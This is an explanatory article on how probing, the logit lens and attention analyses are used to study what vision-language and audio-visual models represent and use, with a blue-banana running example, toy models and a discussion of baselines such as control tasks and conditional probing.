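# What probing and attention analyses can show about reasoning in vision-language and audio-visual models

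## How multimodal models work and four claims about their hidden states

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes in images or video. An audio-visual model takes in sound as well. Both produce text one word-piece at a time, and both compute thousands of intermediate vectors, called hidden states, between the input and the answer. Anyone with a copy of the model can save and inspect these vectors. Researchers mainly do this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the hidden states, or by looking at attention weights, the numbers that set how much one position in the input draws on another. They use the results to draw conclusions about what a model perceives and how it reasons. Some of these conclusions are much stronger than others, and readers can easily take evidence for a weak one as evidence for a strong one.

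The example used throughout is a model that receives a picture of a blue banana and the question "What colour is it?" *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures like this to separate two possible sources of an answer. If the banana were yellow, the answer "yellow" could come from the picture or from the many sentences about yellow bananas in the training text, and we couldn't tell which from the answer alone. With a blue banana, the two sources support different answers, and some models do answer "yellow".

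### From pixels and sound to an answer

Most of these models have the same three parts. A vision encoder (and, for sound, an audio encoder) turns the raw signal into vectors. An adapter, often just a small learned projection, maps those vectors into the space the language model works in. The language model then uses them to generate text. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common design for audio-visual models, which inherited it from vision-language models.

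The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an audio-visual model whose vision encoder cuts a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and then merges each two-by-two block of neighbours into one token. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels therefore gives 1,024 patches and 256 tokens. The banana might cover forty of those tokens, but patches exchange information inside the encoder, so a token over the tabletop may also contain information about the banana. For sound, the model converts the waveform into a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands, and the encoder produces one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds. *OmniGround* (2026) trains a model of this type, whose audio encoder has 32 layers and works with vectors of 1,280 numbers. A linear projection expands these to 2,048 numbers to match the language model. Several of the audio-visual studies examine Qwen2.5-Omni, though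 the Qwen team has since released newer models, including the one in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026).

The model splits the question into tokens and looks up a vector for each. It then puts all the tokens in one sequence, usually with the image tokens before the question. For video with sound, Qwen2.5-Omni splits the input into two-second chunks and puts each chunk's visual tokens before its audio tokens.

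From here on the language model handles all the vectors in the same way. Each layer updates the vector at every position by adding to it. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The term $f_i^{\ell}$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position by itself. In a language model with 36 layers, the banana picture and a five-token question produce more than nine thousand hidden states, so anyone who wants to probe "the hidden states" has to decide which.

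Because layers only add to the running sum at each position, information written there stays until a later layer removes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an analysis of small text-only models. They call this sum the residual stream. A probe may therefore find colour information at a banana token thirty layers after it entered, even if no layer has used it since.

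The model computes its answer at the last position, $N$. It multiplies the state there after the final layer, $L$, by its output matrix $E$ (the unembedding) to get a score, or logit, for every token (word-piece) in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities: $P = \mathrm{softmax}(E h_N^{L})$. *UniPrefill* (2026) notes that the next token depends only on this final state. If the logit for "yellow" is higher than the logit for "blue", "yellow" is the more probable answer.

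### How attention moves information

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their results together. A head multiplies every incoming state by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $i$ meets the keys at positions up to and including $i$, and the match decides the weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

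Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$, which another learned matrix maps back into the residual stream.

Suppose an attention head at the last position can attend to only three positions, and the scaled match scores are 2 for a banana token, 0 for a background token and 0 for the word "colour". The exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, so the banana token gets 79 per cent of the weight and the other two get a little under 11 per cent each. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a similar small calculation to show why the vector at the last position can reflect the whole input, not just the last token.

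Attention weights determine which positions a head reads from, but not what information it moves, which depends on the value vectors. Elhage and colleagues treat the two as separate operations. For example, a head could put 79 per cent of its weight on the banana and move only information about shape. Researchers have long disputed how far attention weights explain a model's answer.

The limit $m \le i$ in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. As *What's in the Image?* (2024) points out, this means information can pass from image tokens to a question that comes after them, but not back. The states at the banana tokens are therefore the same whether the question is "What colour is it?" or "How many are there?", and a probe that finds "blue" there has found something the model computes for any question. The order of two images matters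 for the same reason. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, studied models that must match a point in one picture to a point in another, and observed that the comparison has to run from tokens of the later picture back to the earlier one, or through positions after both. In Qwen2.5-Omni's two-second chunks, sound tokens can draw on the picture tokens in the same chunk, but only picture tokens from the next chunk onward can draw on that sound.

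### Which hidden states can still reach the answer

Zhang and colleagues stress that attention is the only module that moves information between positions. A hidden state at an image or audio position can therefore affect the output only if a later layer attends to it. After the last attention layer, the states at those positions cannot affect the answer.

A toy model with three layers, one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks illustrates this. Each hidden state is a single number, which is evidence for blue if positive and for yellow if negative. The four positions are a start marker, a banana token, the word "colour" and the last position. The value that a position passes on is its current number. The start marker always holds 0, so a position with nothing to retrieve can put all its attention weight there. The model answers "blue" if the final number at the last position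 is above 1, and "yellow" otherwise.

The banana token starts at 4 and everything else at 0. In layer 1 the word "colour" splits its weight evenly between the banana token and the start marker, and so gains 2. In layer 2 the last position puts all its weight on the word "colour" and gains 2. In layer 3 it puts all its weight on the start marker and gains nothing. All other weight in the model goes to the start marker. The last position ends at 2 and the answer is "blue". Now set one state at a time to zero and let the remaining layers run:

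| State set to zero | Layers still to run | Final number at last position | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana token, before layer 1 | 3 | 0 | yellow |
| Banana token, after layer 1 | 2 | 2 | blue |
| Banana token, after layer 2 | 1 | 2 | blue |
| Banana token, after layer 3 | 0 | 2 | blue |
| Word "colour", after layer 1 | 2 | 0 | yellow |
| Word "colour", after layer 2 | 1 | 2 | blue |
| Last position, after layer 2 | 1 | 0 | yellow |

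The banana token always holds the number 4, so a probe would read the colour from it perfectly at every depth. But the answer depends on the token only before layer 1. The reason differs among the rows where the answer stays the same. After layer 1 or 2, the token has no effect because of where the heads attend for this input, and they might attend elsewhere for another question. After layer 3, it has no effect for any input.

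Now suppose that in layer 3 the last position splits its attention weight between the banana token and the start marker. Its number then rises by 2, to 4. Wiping the banana token's state after layer 2 lowers the final number from 4 to 2, but the answer is still "blue". The state affected the number without changing the answer, so many studies track the answer's probability as well as the answer itself.

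Real models seem to behave more like the first version of the toy, though not uniformly. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between chosen groups of positions in LLaVA models, a family of open VLMs, and found that picture information moves into the question tokens in the lower and middle layers, then to the last position in the higher layers. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, found the same route for videos with sound in Qwen2.5-Omni. When they stopped all text positions from attending to audio and video tokens from layer 31 of 36 upwards, accuracy on a four-option test went from 42.24 to 42.52 per cent. Accuracy on this test therefore did not depend on anything a probe might find at the audio and video positions in those layers. But *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that in LLaVA 1.5,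 blocking the last position from attending to the relevant object's tokens in middle-to-late layers hurts performance, which suggests there is also a direct route. The route probably varies with the model and the task, so it should be measured each time. *POP* (2026), a study of how to make models cheaper to run, gives more indirect support for the first version. It estimates that the final layers have close to zero importance while the model processes the prompt, but extremely high importance while it produces the answer.

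Answers longer than one token are only slightly more complicated. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the last prompt position predicts the first output token, and that for later tokens the model normally reuses the keys and values it stored for earlier positions. A banana token that didn't affect the first word could therefore still affect the fifth. Its final-layer state couldn't affect either word, because the model computes each layer's keys and values from the state that enters that layer, and the final-layer state doesn't enter another layer.

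The rule as given here covers Qwen2.5-Omni's written answers but not necessarily its spoken ones, because a separate speech module takes hidden representations directly from the text model. Some newer designs, of the kind *UniPrefill* describes, mix full attention with layers that need less compute, such as linear attention. These layers also move information between positions, so "attends to" in the rule has to cover them, even where they produce no ordinary attention map.

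### Four claims about the colour

A researcher who has run the blue banana through a model might claim any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. The colour is *decodable*: a probe can recover it from the hidden states.
2. The colour is *readable by the output layer*: the model's own output matrix, applied to a hidden state, gives scores that reflect it.
3. The colour is *used*: the model relies on it for this answer.
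4. The colour is *a step in a reasoning process*: the model derives something further from it, and the answer depends on the result.

The methods for testing these claims come from research on text-only models. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) credit nostalgebraist (2020) with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to earlier layers, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) with one of the main warnings about probes. Zhang and colleagues took attention knockout, their method of blocking attention, from work by Geva and others on how language models recall facts.

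To test decodability, researchers measure a probe's accuracy on held-out images and compare it with suitable baselines. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but low accuracy doesn't prove that it is absent. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained linear probes for objects and their typical colours at successive stages of several VLMs. In two of them, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, the information became harder to decode in the vision encoder and then easier again after the adapter. The adapter receives only the encoder's output, so that output must have contained the information in a form the probe could not easily read.

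The logit lens tests whether the output layer can read the colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the hidden state at the last position after each layer, apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and compare the scores for "blue" and "yellow", as if the model had to answer at that point. The lens can miss a colour that a probe finds. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, with the colour stored in the second, and the output matrix computes the scores for "blue" and "yellow" from the first alone. A probe could easily read the colour from the second number, but that number would not affect the lens's scores. This can happen at intermediate layers of real models because, as Lu and colleagues note, training does not encourage those layers to stay compatible with the output matrix. Failing to find the colour with the lens is therefore weak evidence that it is absent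 or unused.

The output layer may be able to read the colour even if the model doesn't use it, although the field's vocabulary encourages the opposite conclusion. *From Representation to Readout* (2026), for instance, uses the term "used information" for what the output matrix exposes at a layer, which is readability in the terms above. A counterexample from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) carries over to the banana. Suppose the score for "yellow" is always 5, and the score for "blue" is 3 when the banana is blue and 1 when it is yellow. The banana's colour can then be read from the score for "blue" without error, but the model answers "yellow" every time. This example concerns the last step, where the model does apply its output matrix. At an intermediate layer or an image position, only the researcher applies the lens, so "blue" may be readable there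 even if no later layer uses it.

To show that a model uses colour information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes in the predicted direction. In the toy model, replacing the banana token's 4 with −4 before layer 1 changes the answer to "yellow", while the same replacement after layer 1 does nothing, even though a probe could not tell the two states apart. *Seen but Unsaid* reports a similar test on real models. Zhang asked them which of four shapes in a second picture matched a marked shape in the first. The VLM Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41 per cent of the time, while a probe on the state at the answer position reached 64 per cent. Zhang then removed the component of the state that the probe relied on, or scaled it up by two or four, and accuracy moved by at most 0.2 percentage points. An unresponsive layer would have given the same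 null result, so Zhang also pushed the state directly towards another answer letter. This had a small effect, switching about 3 per cent of the answers in this task, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for random pushes. The experiment is good evidence that the output did not depend on the signal the probe found at that layer, but the model may still have used the comparison in another form or elsewhere.

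A successful linear probe does not establish that a model uses the colour, and a failed one does not rule it out, because the model might use the colour in a form that the probe misses.

The claim about reasoning requires still more evidence. "What colour is it?" is a poor test because the model could link blue patches directly to the word "blue", which would count as use but involve no intermediate step. "Is this its usual colour?" is better because answering it by reasoning requires combining the colour in the picture with the fruit's usual colour. If the model does this, its answer should change from "no" to "yes" when the internal colour is changed to yellow, and also when the colour is left alone and the fruit is changed to a blueberry. A model that had only learned to say "no" to blue fruit would pass the first test but fail the second. Showing that the colour affects the answer therefore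 does not establish that the model compared it with the fruit's usual colour.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) gave VLMs problems in which exactly one subset of the candidate items is a valid solution. It trained one probe to predict whether a given item belongs to that subset and another to predict whether the model's answer would be valid as a whole. Membership was easier to decode than success, most clearly with four candidates and less so as the number grew. The paper does not conclude that the model had already solved the problem internally, because a probe can use information that the model fails to use when generating its answer. The membership probe also tests one candidate at a time, so even a perfect score would not show that the model had assembled the subset.

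## Training a probe and testing what it shows

Training a probe to detect the banana's colour takes some labelled pictures, a copy of the model and a little routine code, and the probe is often highly accurate. Interpreting that accuracy is much harder, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model.

### The procedure

The researcher first has to define the property the probe should detect. "The colour of the banana" could mean the colour in the picture or the fruit's usual colour. These nearly always match in ordinary photographs, so a probe trained on them could learn either one. To separate the two, the researcher can use pictures in which every fruit appears equally often in every colour.

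Researchers must also choose which token positions to probe. Because of the causal mask, the states at the banana tokens can't contain information from a later question, but the state at the last position can. States at the words of the answer are riskier, because a probe there may only recover the word "blue" the model has just written. To cover many positions at once, researchers usually average their states, which is called mean pooling. If the banana covers 40 of 256 image tokens, those tokens make up only 16 per cent of the average, so a failed probe on the average is weak evidence that the banana tokens lack the information.

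Most studies train a separate probe for each layer. Those that report only the best layer have to pick it on validation data and then test it on fresh data, because the top score may be partly luck. If a thousand probes have learned nothing and each is tested on its own set of 100 yes/no examples, they will average 50 per cent, but the best will typically score about 66 per cent.

No image, speaker or scene should appear in both the training set and the test set. All crops of one photograph should go in the same set, as should all clips from one recording and all rewordings of one question. If crops of one photograph are in both sets, the probe can label the test crops correctly by matching them to the training crops.

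For a yes/no property, the usual linear probe is logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the frozen hidden state, and the probe learns only the weights $w$ and the number $b$. Training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives to "yes" for example $i$. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and the researcher picks its strength $\lambda$ on validation data. It matters because hidden states are long. If each state has 2,048 numbers, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 training examples perfectly, including a random one. Only accuracy on the test half counts, and even that needs a comparison. If 70 per cent of the test bananas are yellow, a probe that always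 guesses "yellow" scores 70 per cent.

### Memorised labels and leftover properties

Text-only research produced the first systematic check on how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an older text model that gives each word a vector reflecting its sentence. They then assigned a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary and used it as the label wherever that word occurred, so that "banana" might be a verb throughout. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called predicting these labels a control task and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels.

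A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

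For pictures, the equivalent control gives every kind of fruit a random colour label. This control is informative only if the same kinds appear in both the training and test halves of the data. Otherwise, the probe has not learned labels for the test fruits, so its control accuracy falls to chance.

The control labels should preserve whichever shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a text-only study, probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another (0.5 is chance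 and 1 is perfect). Probes on video need the same control if the event of interest usually comes late in the clip.

High selectivity doesn't prove that a representation encodes the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, interprets it that way. If most of the blue bananas come from one photo studio, a probe can read the background instead of the fruit, and its selectivity will still be high because the background doesn't predict the random labels. Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48 per cent on a control task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Each word always gets the same random label, and hidden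 states carry the word's identity, so they can help the probe predict the label.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) add in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

A different approach is to measure how much effort the probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on to the end. A label to which the probe gave probability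 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, one at 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one at 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $t_i$ is the number of examples sent by the end of block $i$, $x$ stands for the hidden states and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

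On ELMo's input layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3 per cent) than for real parts of speech (93.7 per cent). But the code for the random labels was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173, because the probe needed many more examples to learn them. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer and report that accuracy was misleading for eight of them and code length for none. *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly argues that researchers should report the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, because each is easy to game alone.

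None of these measures addresses properties that a model encodes but doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these models still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50. When the same design was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, the probe's accuracy was 82.9 per cent. Much of the signal came from pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

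Besides word vectors, a VLM starts with a vision encoder that has usually been trained separately on huge numbers of images. This encoder may pass on information about colour, texture and lighting whether or not the language model needs it.

### Information and ease of access

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more basic objection, about what probing measures at all. They treat a probe as an estimate of mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $Y$, an input $X$ and a hidden state $R$ computed from that input,

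$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;X)$$

By the data-processing inequality, computation can lose information about the label but can't add any. The text model BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different states, so we know without training a probe that its states for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A vision encoder, by contrast, may discard detail from a picture, but the hidden states still can't contain more information about the banana's colour than the pixels and the question do.

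On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, even if it is complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. Pimentel and colleagues did this for BERT in eleven languages, comparing it with word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave more information about parts of speech than those vectors did in only five of the languages, and its largest advantage on a harder grammatical task was about 12 per cent.

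The main reply is that mutual information is the wrong quantity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because the measure allows an observer unlimited computation. They build instead on Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who limit the observer to a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, such as linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $R$ is

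$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

which is the lowest average cost, in bits, that any member of the family can achieve. The usable information is the drop from the uncertainty without $R$ to this value. Unlike mutual information, it can grow through computation.

For example, suppose one number is 1 if a video shows a dog and 0 otherwise, a second is 1 if the soundtrack contains a bark and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The label is whether the two numbers match. Together the numbers determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But logistic regression on the two numbers can do no better than assign every case a probability of one half, so the information it can use is 0 bits. If a layer compares the numbers and adds the result as a third number, the usable information rises to 1 bit,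 while the mutual information stays the same. A logistic regression probe that can predict the label after this layer but not before it has therefore detected a computation by the model.

Pimentel and colleagues largely anticipated this reply. They accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define "easier" more carefully. A successful probe supports a claim about what that type of probe can extract, such as "a linear classifier can read the colour at layer 20". Linear probes are a reasonable default for language models because attention heads also read hidden states through learned matrices, but feed-forward networks can extract information that a linear probe misses.

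Hewitt and colleagues also improved the way researchers subtract a baseline. Suppose a hidden state contains the colour of unusual bananas only, and a baseline contains the usual colour of each fruit. The state's probe will score worse than the baseline's, even though the state adds something new. Conditional probing trains one probe on both together and another on the baseline $B$ with zeros in place of the state $R$:

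$$\text{Perf}([B; R]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between ELMo's two upper layers when measured by plain subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits when measured by conditional probing.

### Baselines for the question, the picture and the sound

The first multimodal probing studies examined models that processed words and image regions with encoders related to BERT. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work. According to the survey, Cao and colleagues (2020) found that a summary position drew more on the text than on the image, and Salin and colleagues (2022) found that models handled size and position poorly and relied on textual bias. Image positions in those encoders could also attend to the words, which the causal mask prevents in current VLMs when the question follows the image. Findings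 about particular token positions therefore don't carry over to current VLMs, though textual bias remains a concern.

The question often reveals part of the answer. A *question-only* baseline trains a classifier on the question's text, or on the model's states when it receives no picture, and shows how accurate a probe could be without visual information. If the probe is applied to the model's response, the baseline has to include that text too.

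In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied "mirages", answers that appear to rest on an image but that the model also gives without one. They ran Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct on medical and academic questions, with and without the image. They labelled a response mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model without the image said that it couldn't tell. They then trained linear probes to predict this label from hidden states recorded with the image present.

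For a text baseline, they trained a simple classifier (Naive Bayes) on the words and word pairs in the responses. They also built contrastive pairs to remove obvious textual cues. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times, and the researchers kept questions for which some wordings produced a mirage and others didn't, so that both members of a pair shared an image and almost the same question. On the combined benchmarks, with chance at about 50 per cent, the results were:

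| Model and training data | Linear probe | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis, all examples | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen, all examples | 59.0% | 72.8% |
| Ovis, contrastive pairs | 72.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, contrastive pairs | 61.2% | 52.2% |

With all examples, the words of the response predicted the label better than the hidden states did. Without the text baseline, the probe's 71.4 per cent would have looked like evidence of something beyond the text. The contrastive pairs give better evidence, with the probes 7 to 9 points ahead. A stronger text classifier might still close that gap, because the probes used hidden states averaged over the whole response, which reflect its meaning and style as well as its individual words. On one benchmark, where Ovis had only 18 contrastive examples, a probe on the feed-forward outputs scored 63.3 per cent, below the text baseline's 66.7.

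The highest-scoring probes in *Mirage Probes* use the difference between the model's states with and without the picture. On contrastive pairs, they score 91.8 per cent for Ovis and 77.4 per cent for Qwen. These scores are hard to interpret because the labels also come from comparing the two runs. If the states without the picture come from the model's response, a probe only has to detect that the model declined to answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise that mirages have two sources, text statistics and imagined visual content, but describe their evidence as correlational.

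Training a new probe on the model's states after removing the picture or sound from its input shows what information the remaining inputs can supply. But a blank image or silence may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and that alone could change the states. Swapping pictures or soundtracks between examples breaks their link with the label while keeping each input normal.

Exchanging soundtracks between videos is especially useful for testing audio-visual models, because sound and picture usually agree. Suppose a probe predicts whether a video contains the sound of rain, and in 90 per cent of videos rain is either both visible and audible or neither. A probe that uses only information from the picture will score 90 per cent on a property of the sound. This can happen even when the probe reads states at audio positions, since in Qwen2.5-Omni those positions can attend to picture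 tokens in the same two-second chunk. If we exchange the soundtracks so that picture and sound always disagree, the same probe will score 0 per cent, which exposes the shortcut. This doesn't show whether the sound is decodable, because the probe may have learned to use the picture as the easier cue. To find out, we have to train a new probe on videos whose soundtracks were exchanged at random. We can also use conditional probing, with the vision encoder's output as the baseline.

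Probing the encoder's output alone shows whether a property becomes readable before or inside the language model. Ben-Levi and colleagues found no sign of the mirage label in the vision encoder or the projection after it, so whatever their probes detected became readable only in the language model. Simple properties such as colour are often already readable from the encoder's output. If a linear probe reads colour as well from that output as from layer 20 of the language model, the layer 20 result shows that the language model preserved the colour, but gives no reason to think it worked the colour out there.

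A *randomly initialised* model has the same architecture but no training. It is a strong baseline because random layers still mix information from different positions and pass much of it on. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised everything above them. A probe on the first random layer identified parts of speech with 95.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.8 for the trained model and 91.3 for the word vectors alone. The code lengths were further apart, at 294 kilobits for the random layer and 192 for the trained one. In a VLM, randomising only the language model and keeping the trained vision encoder tests what the language model's training contributed, while randomising everything tests what the architecture and the input contribute.

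### Comparing a VLM with its text-only parent

Most VLMs are built from an already trained language model, so a property in their hidden states may predate their visual training. If the parent model is available, researchers can give both models the same text and compare the probes. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) did this in *A Failure of Imagination* to test whether learning to process images also makes a model's representations of text more visual. They compared Qwen 2.5 with its vision-trained version, and Mistral NeMo with Pixtral.

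The inputs were short programs that draw up to eight rectangles and trapeziums, one line at a time in shuffled order. Counting each kind of shape is easy from the finished picture but hard from the code. For each of six layers, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the code and trained linear probes to predict the number of rectangles and of trapeziums, from 0 to 8. They split 12,000 scenes into 80 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing, and repeated the whole procedure on randomly initialised models.

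The probes did clearly better on trained models than on random ones, but about equally well on the vision-trained models and their parents. A second type of probe, which matched the states for each program to an image encoder's vector for the finished picture, gave the same result. When answering from the code alone, the vision-trained models also counted no better than their parents. The study left LLaVA out of the probing because it was right only 6 per cent of the time even with the picture, so a failure with the code would have been weak evidence.

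When two probes score the same, the method may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. Singh and colleagues partly address this by training a smaller Qwen model to produce, from the code, the hidden states it would have formed from the picture. The probes scored higher on this model, so the method can detect this kind of change, although the researchers caution that training on similar programs may have raised the scores by itself.

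The probes' success on all the trained models is weaker evidence that these models represent shapes. Every rectangle and every trapezium takes four lines of code, so program length reveals the total number of shapes. Under the paper's sampling rules, guessing that half the shapes are rectangles would give the right count in about 37 per cent of scenes, against 11 per cent for a random choice among nine counts. Random models only partly control for this, because training may make program length easier for a probe to read. The comparison between a vision-trained model and its parent is less affected, because both receive the same programs.

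### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher has 5,000 short clips cut from 1,000 recordings, and rain is audible in half of the clips. She runs an audio-visual model on each clip with a question about the scene and averages the layer 20 states over the audio positions. She then trains a linear probe on these averages to predict whether rain is audible, using 4,000 randomly chosen clips for training and the other 1,000 for testing. The probe scores 84 per cent on the test clips. This score alone does not show that the model recognises the sound of rain.

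She then runs the baselines. From the third row on, all clips from a recording stay in the same half. She trains a new probe wherever the inputs change.

| Baseline | Accuracy | What it means for the 84 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50% | The probe beats guessing |
| A random label for each recording | 70% | The probe can recognise recordings; its selectivity is 14 points |
| No recording in both halves | 78% | Shared recordings were worth about 6 points |
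| The text-only parent, given the question | 56% | The question gives a little away |
| The model without the sound | 72% | Picture and question can supply most of the remaining accuracy |
| The model with soundtracks exchanged at random | 65% | The sound itself is decodable, but weakly |
| The audio encoder alone, same exchanged clips | 75% | The sound was easier to read before it reached the language model |
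| An untrained language model, same exchanged clips | 60% | Most of the 15 points above chance don't depend on the language model's training |

The test half contains only about 200 recordings, and results for clips from the same recording tend to agree. The standard error on the 65 per cent is therefore between 1.5 points, if the clips were independent, and 3.4 points, if each recording counted only once. The advantage over chance is well supported, but the 5-point difference between the trained and untrained language models might not appear in another sample of recordings.

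She can now write that a linear classifier detects the sound of rain in the layer-20 states better than chance, but less well than in the audio encoder's output. She has no good evidence that the language model made the sound easier to detect, and none yet that it uses the sound to answer.

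## Comparing a probe with the model's own answer

When a probe predicts "blue" from a model's hidden states but the model answers "yellow", researchers often conclude that the model knows the colour but fails to say it. This is probably the most common argument in the field. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) makes it using very simple pictures. VLMs often failed to detect whether two circles overlapped, but linear probes on the frozen features of two open models' vision encoders could detect this. One encoder's probes scored 100 per cent on both tasks tested. The paper concludes that the language models have the visual information but fail to turn it into correct words.

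According to *Seen but Unsaid*, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that simple readouts beat the full VLM on vision-centred tasks, and they blamed the language model's use of the visual information. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, add that some of this information was easy to recover from intermediate layers of the vision encoder. When a VLM does worse than its own encoder, a probe on the encoder can't show whether the adapter or the language model loses the information. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, therefore compared the model's answers with probes at the encoder, the projection after it and the language model's output.

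Most of these comparisons are between a classifier trained on the task and a general model that has only seen the question, so we should expect some gap even if nothing has gone wrong inside the model.

### Measuring the gap fairly

Researchers should at least test the probe and the model on the same items, with the same possible answers and the same metric. If the probe chooses among eight colours while the model can write anything, the model may lose marks for answering "turquoise" because it isn't one of the eight. The usual remedy is forced choice, in which the researcher compares the model's scores for only the eight colour words and takes the highest as its answer.

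Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) met these conditions in a text-only study, *Decodable but Not Actionable*. They gave eight language models technical drawings written out as lists of shapes and coordinates, and asked which of eight relations, such as "parallel", "tangent" or no constraint, held between two shapes. For each model, they tested linear probes and forced-choice answers on the same 2,000 held-out pairs. The metric was macro-F1, which gives every relation equal weight and has a reference level of 0.125 for guessing. The probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, and the models' own answers between 0.028 and 0.344.

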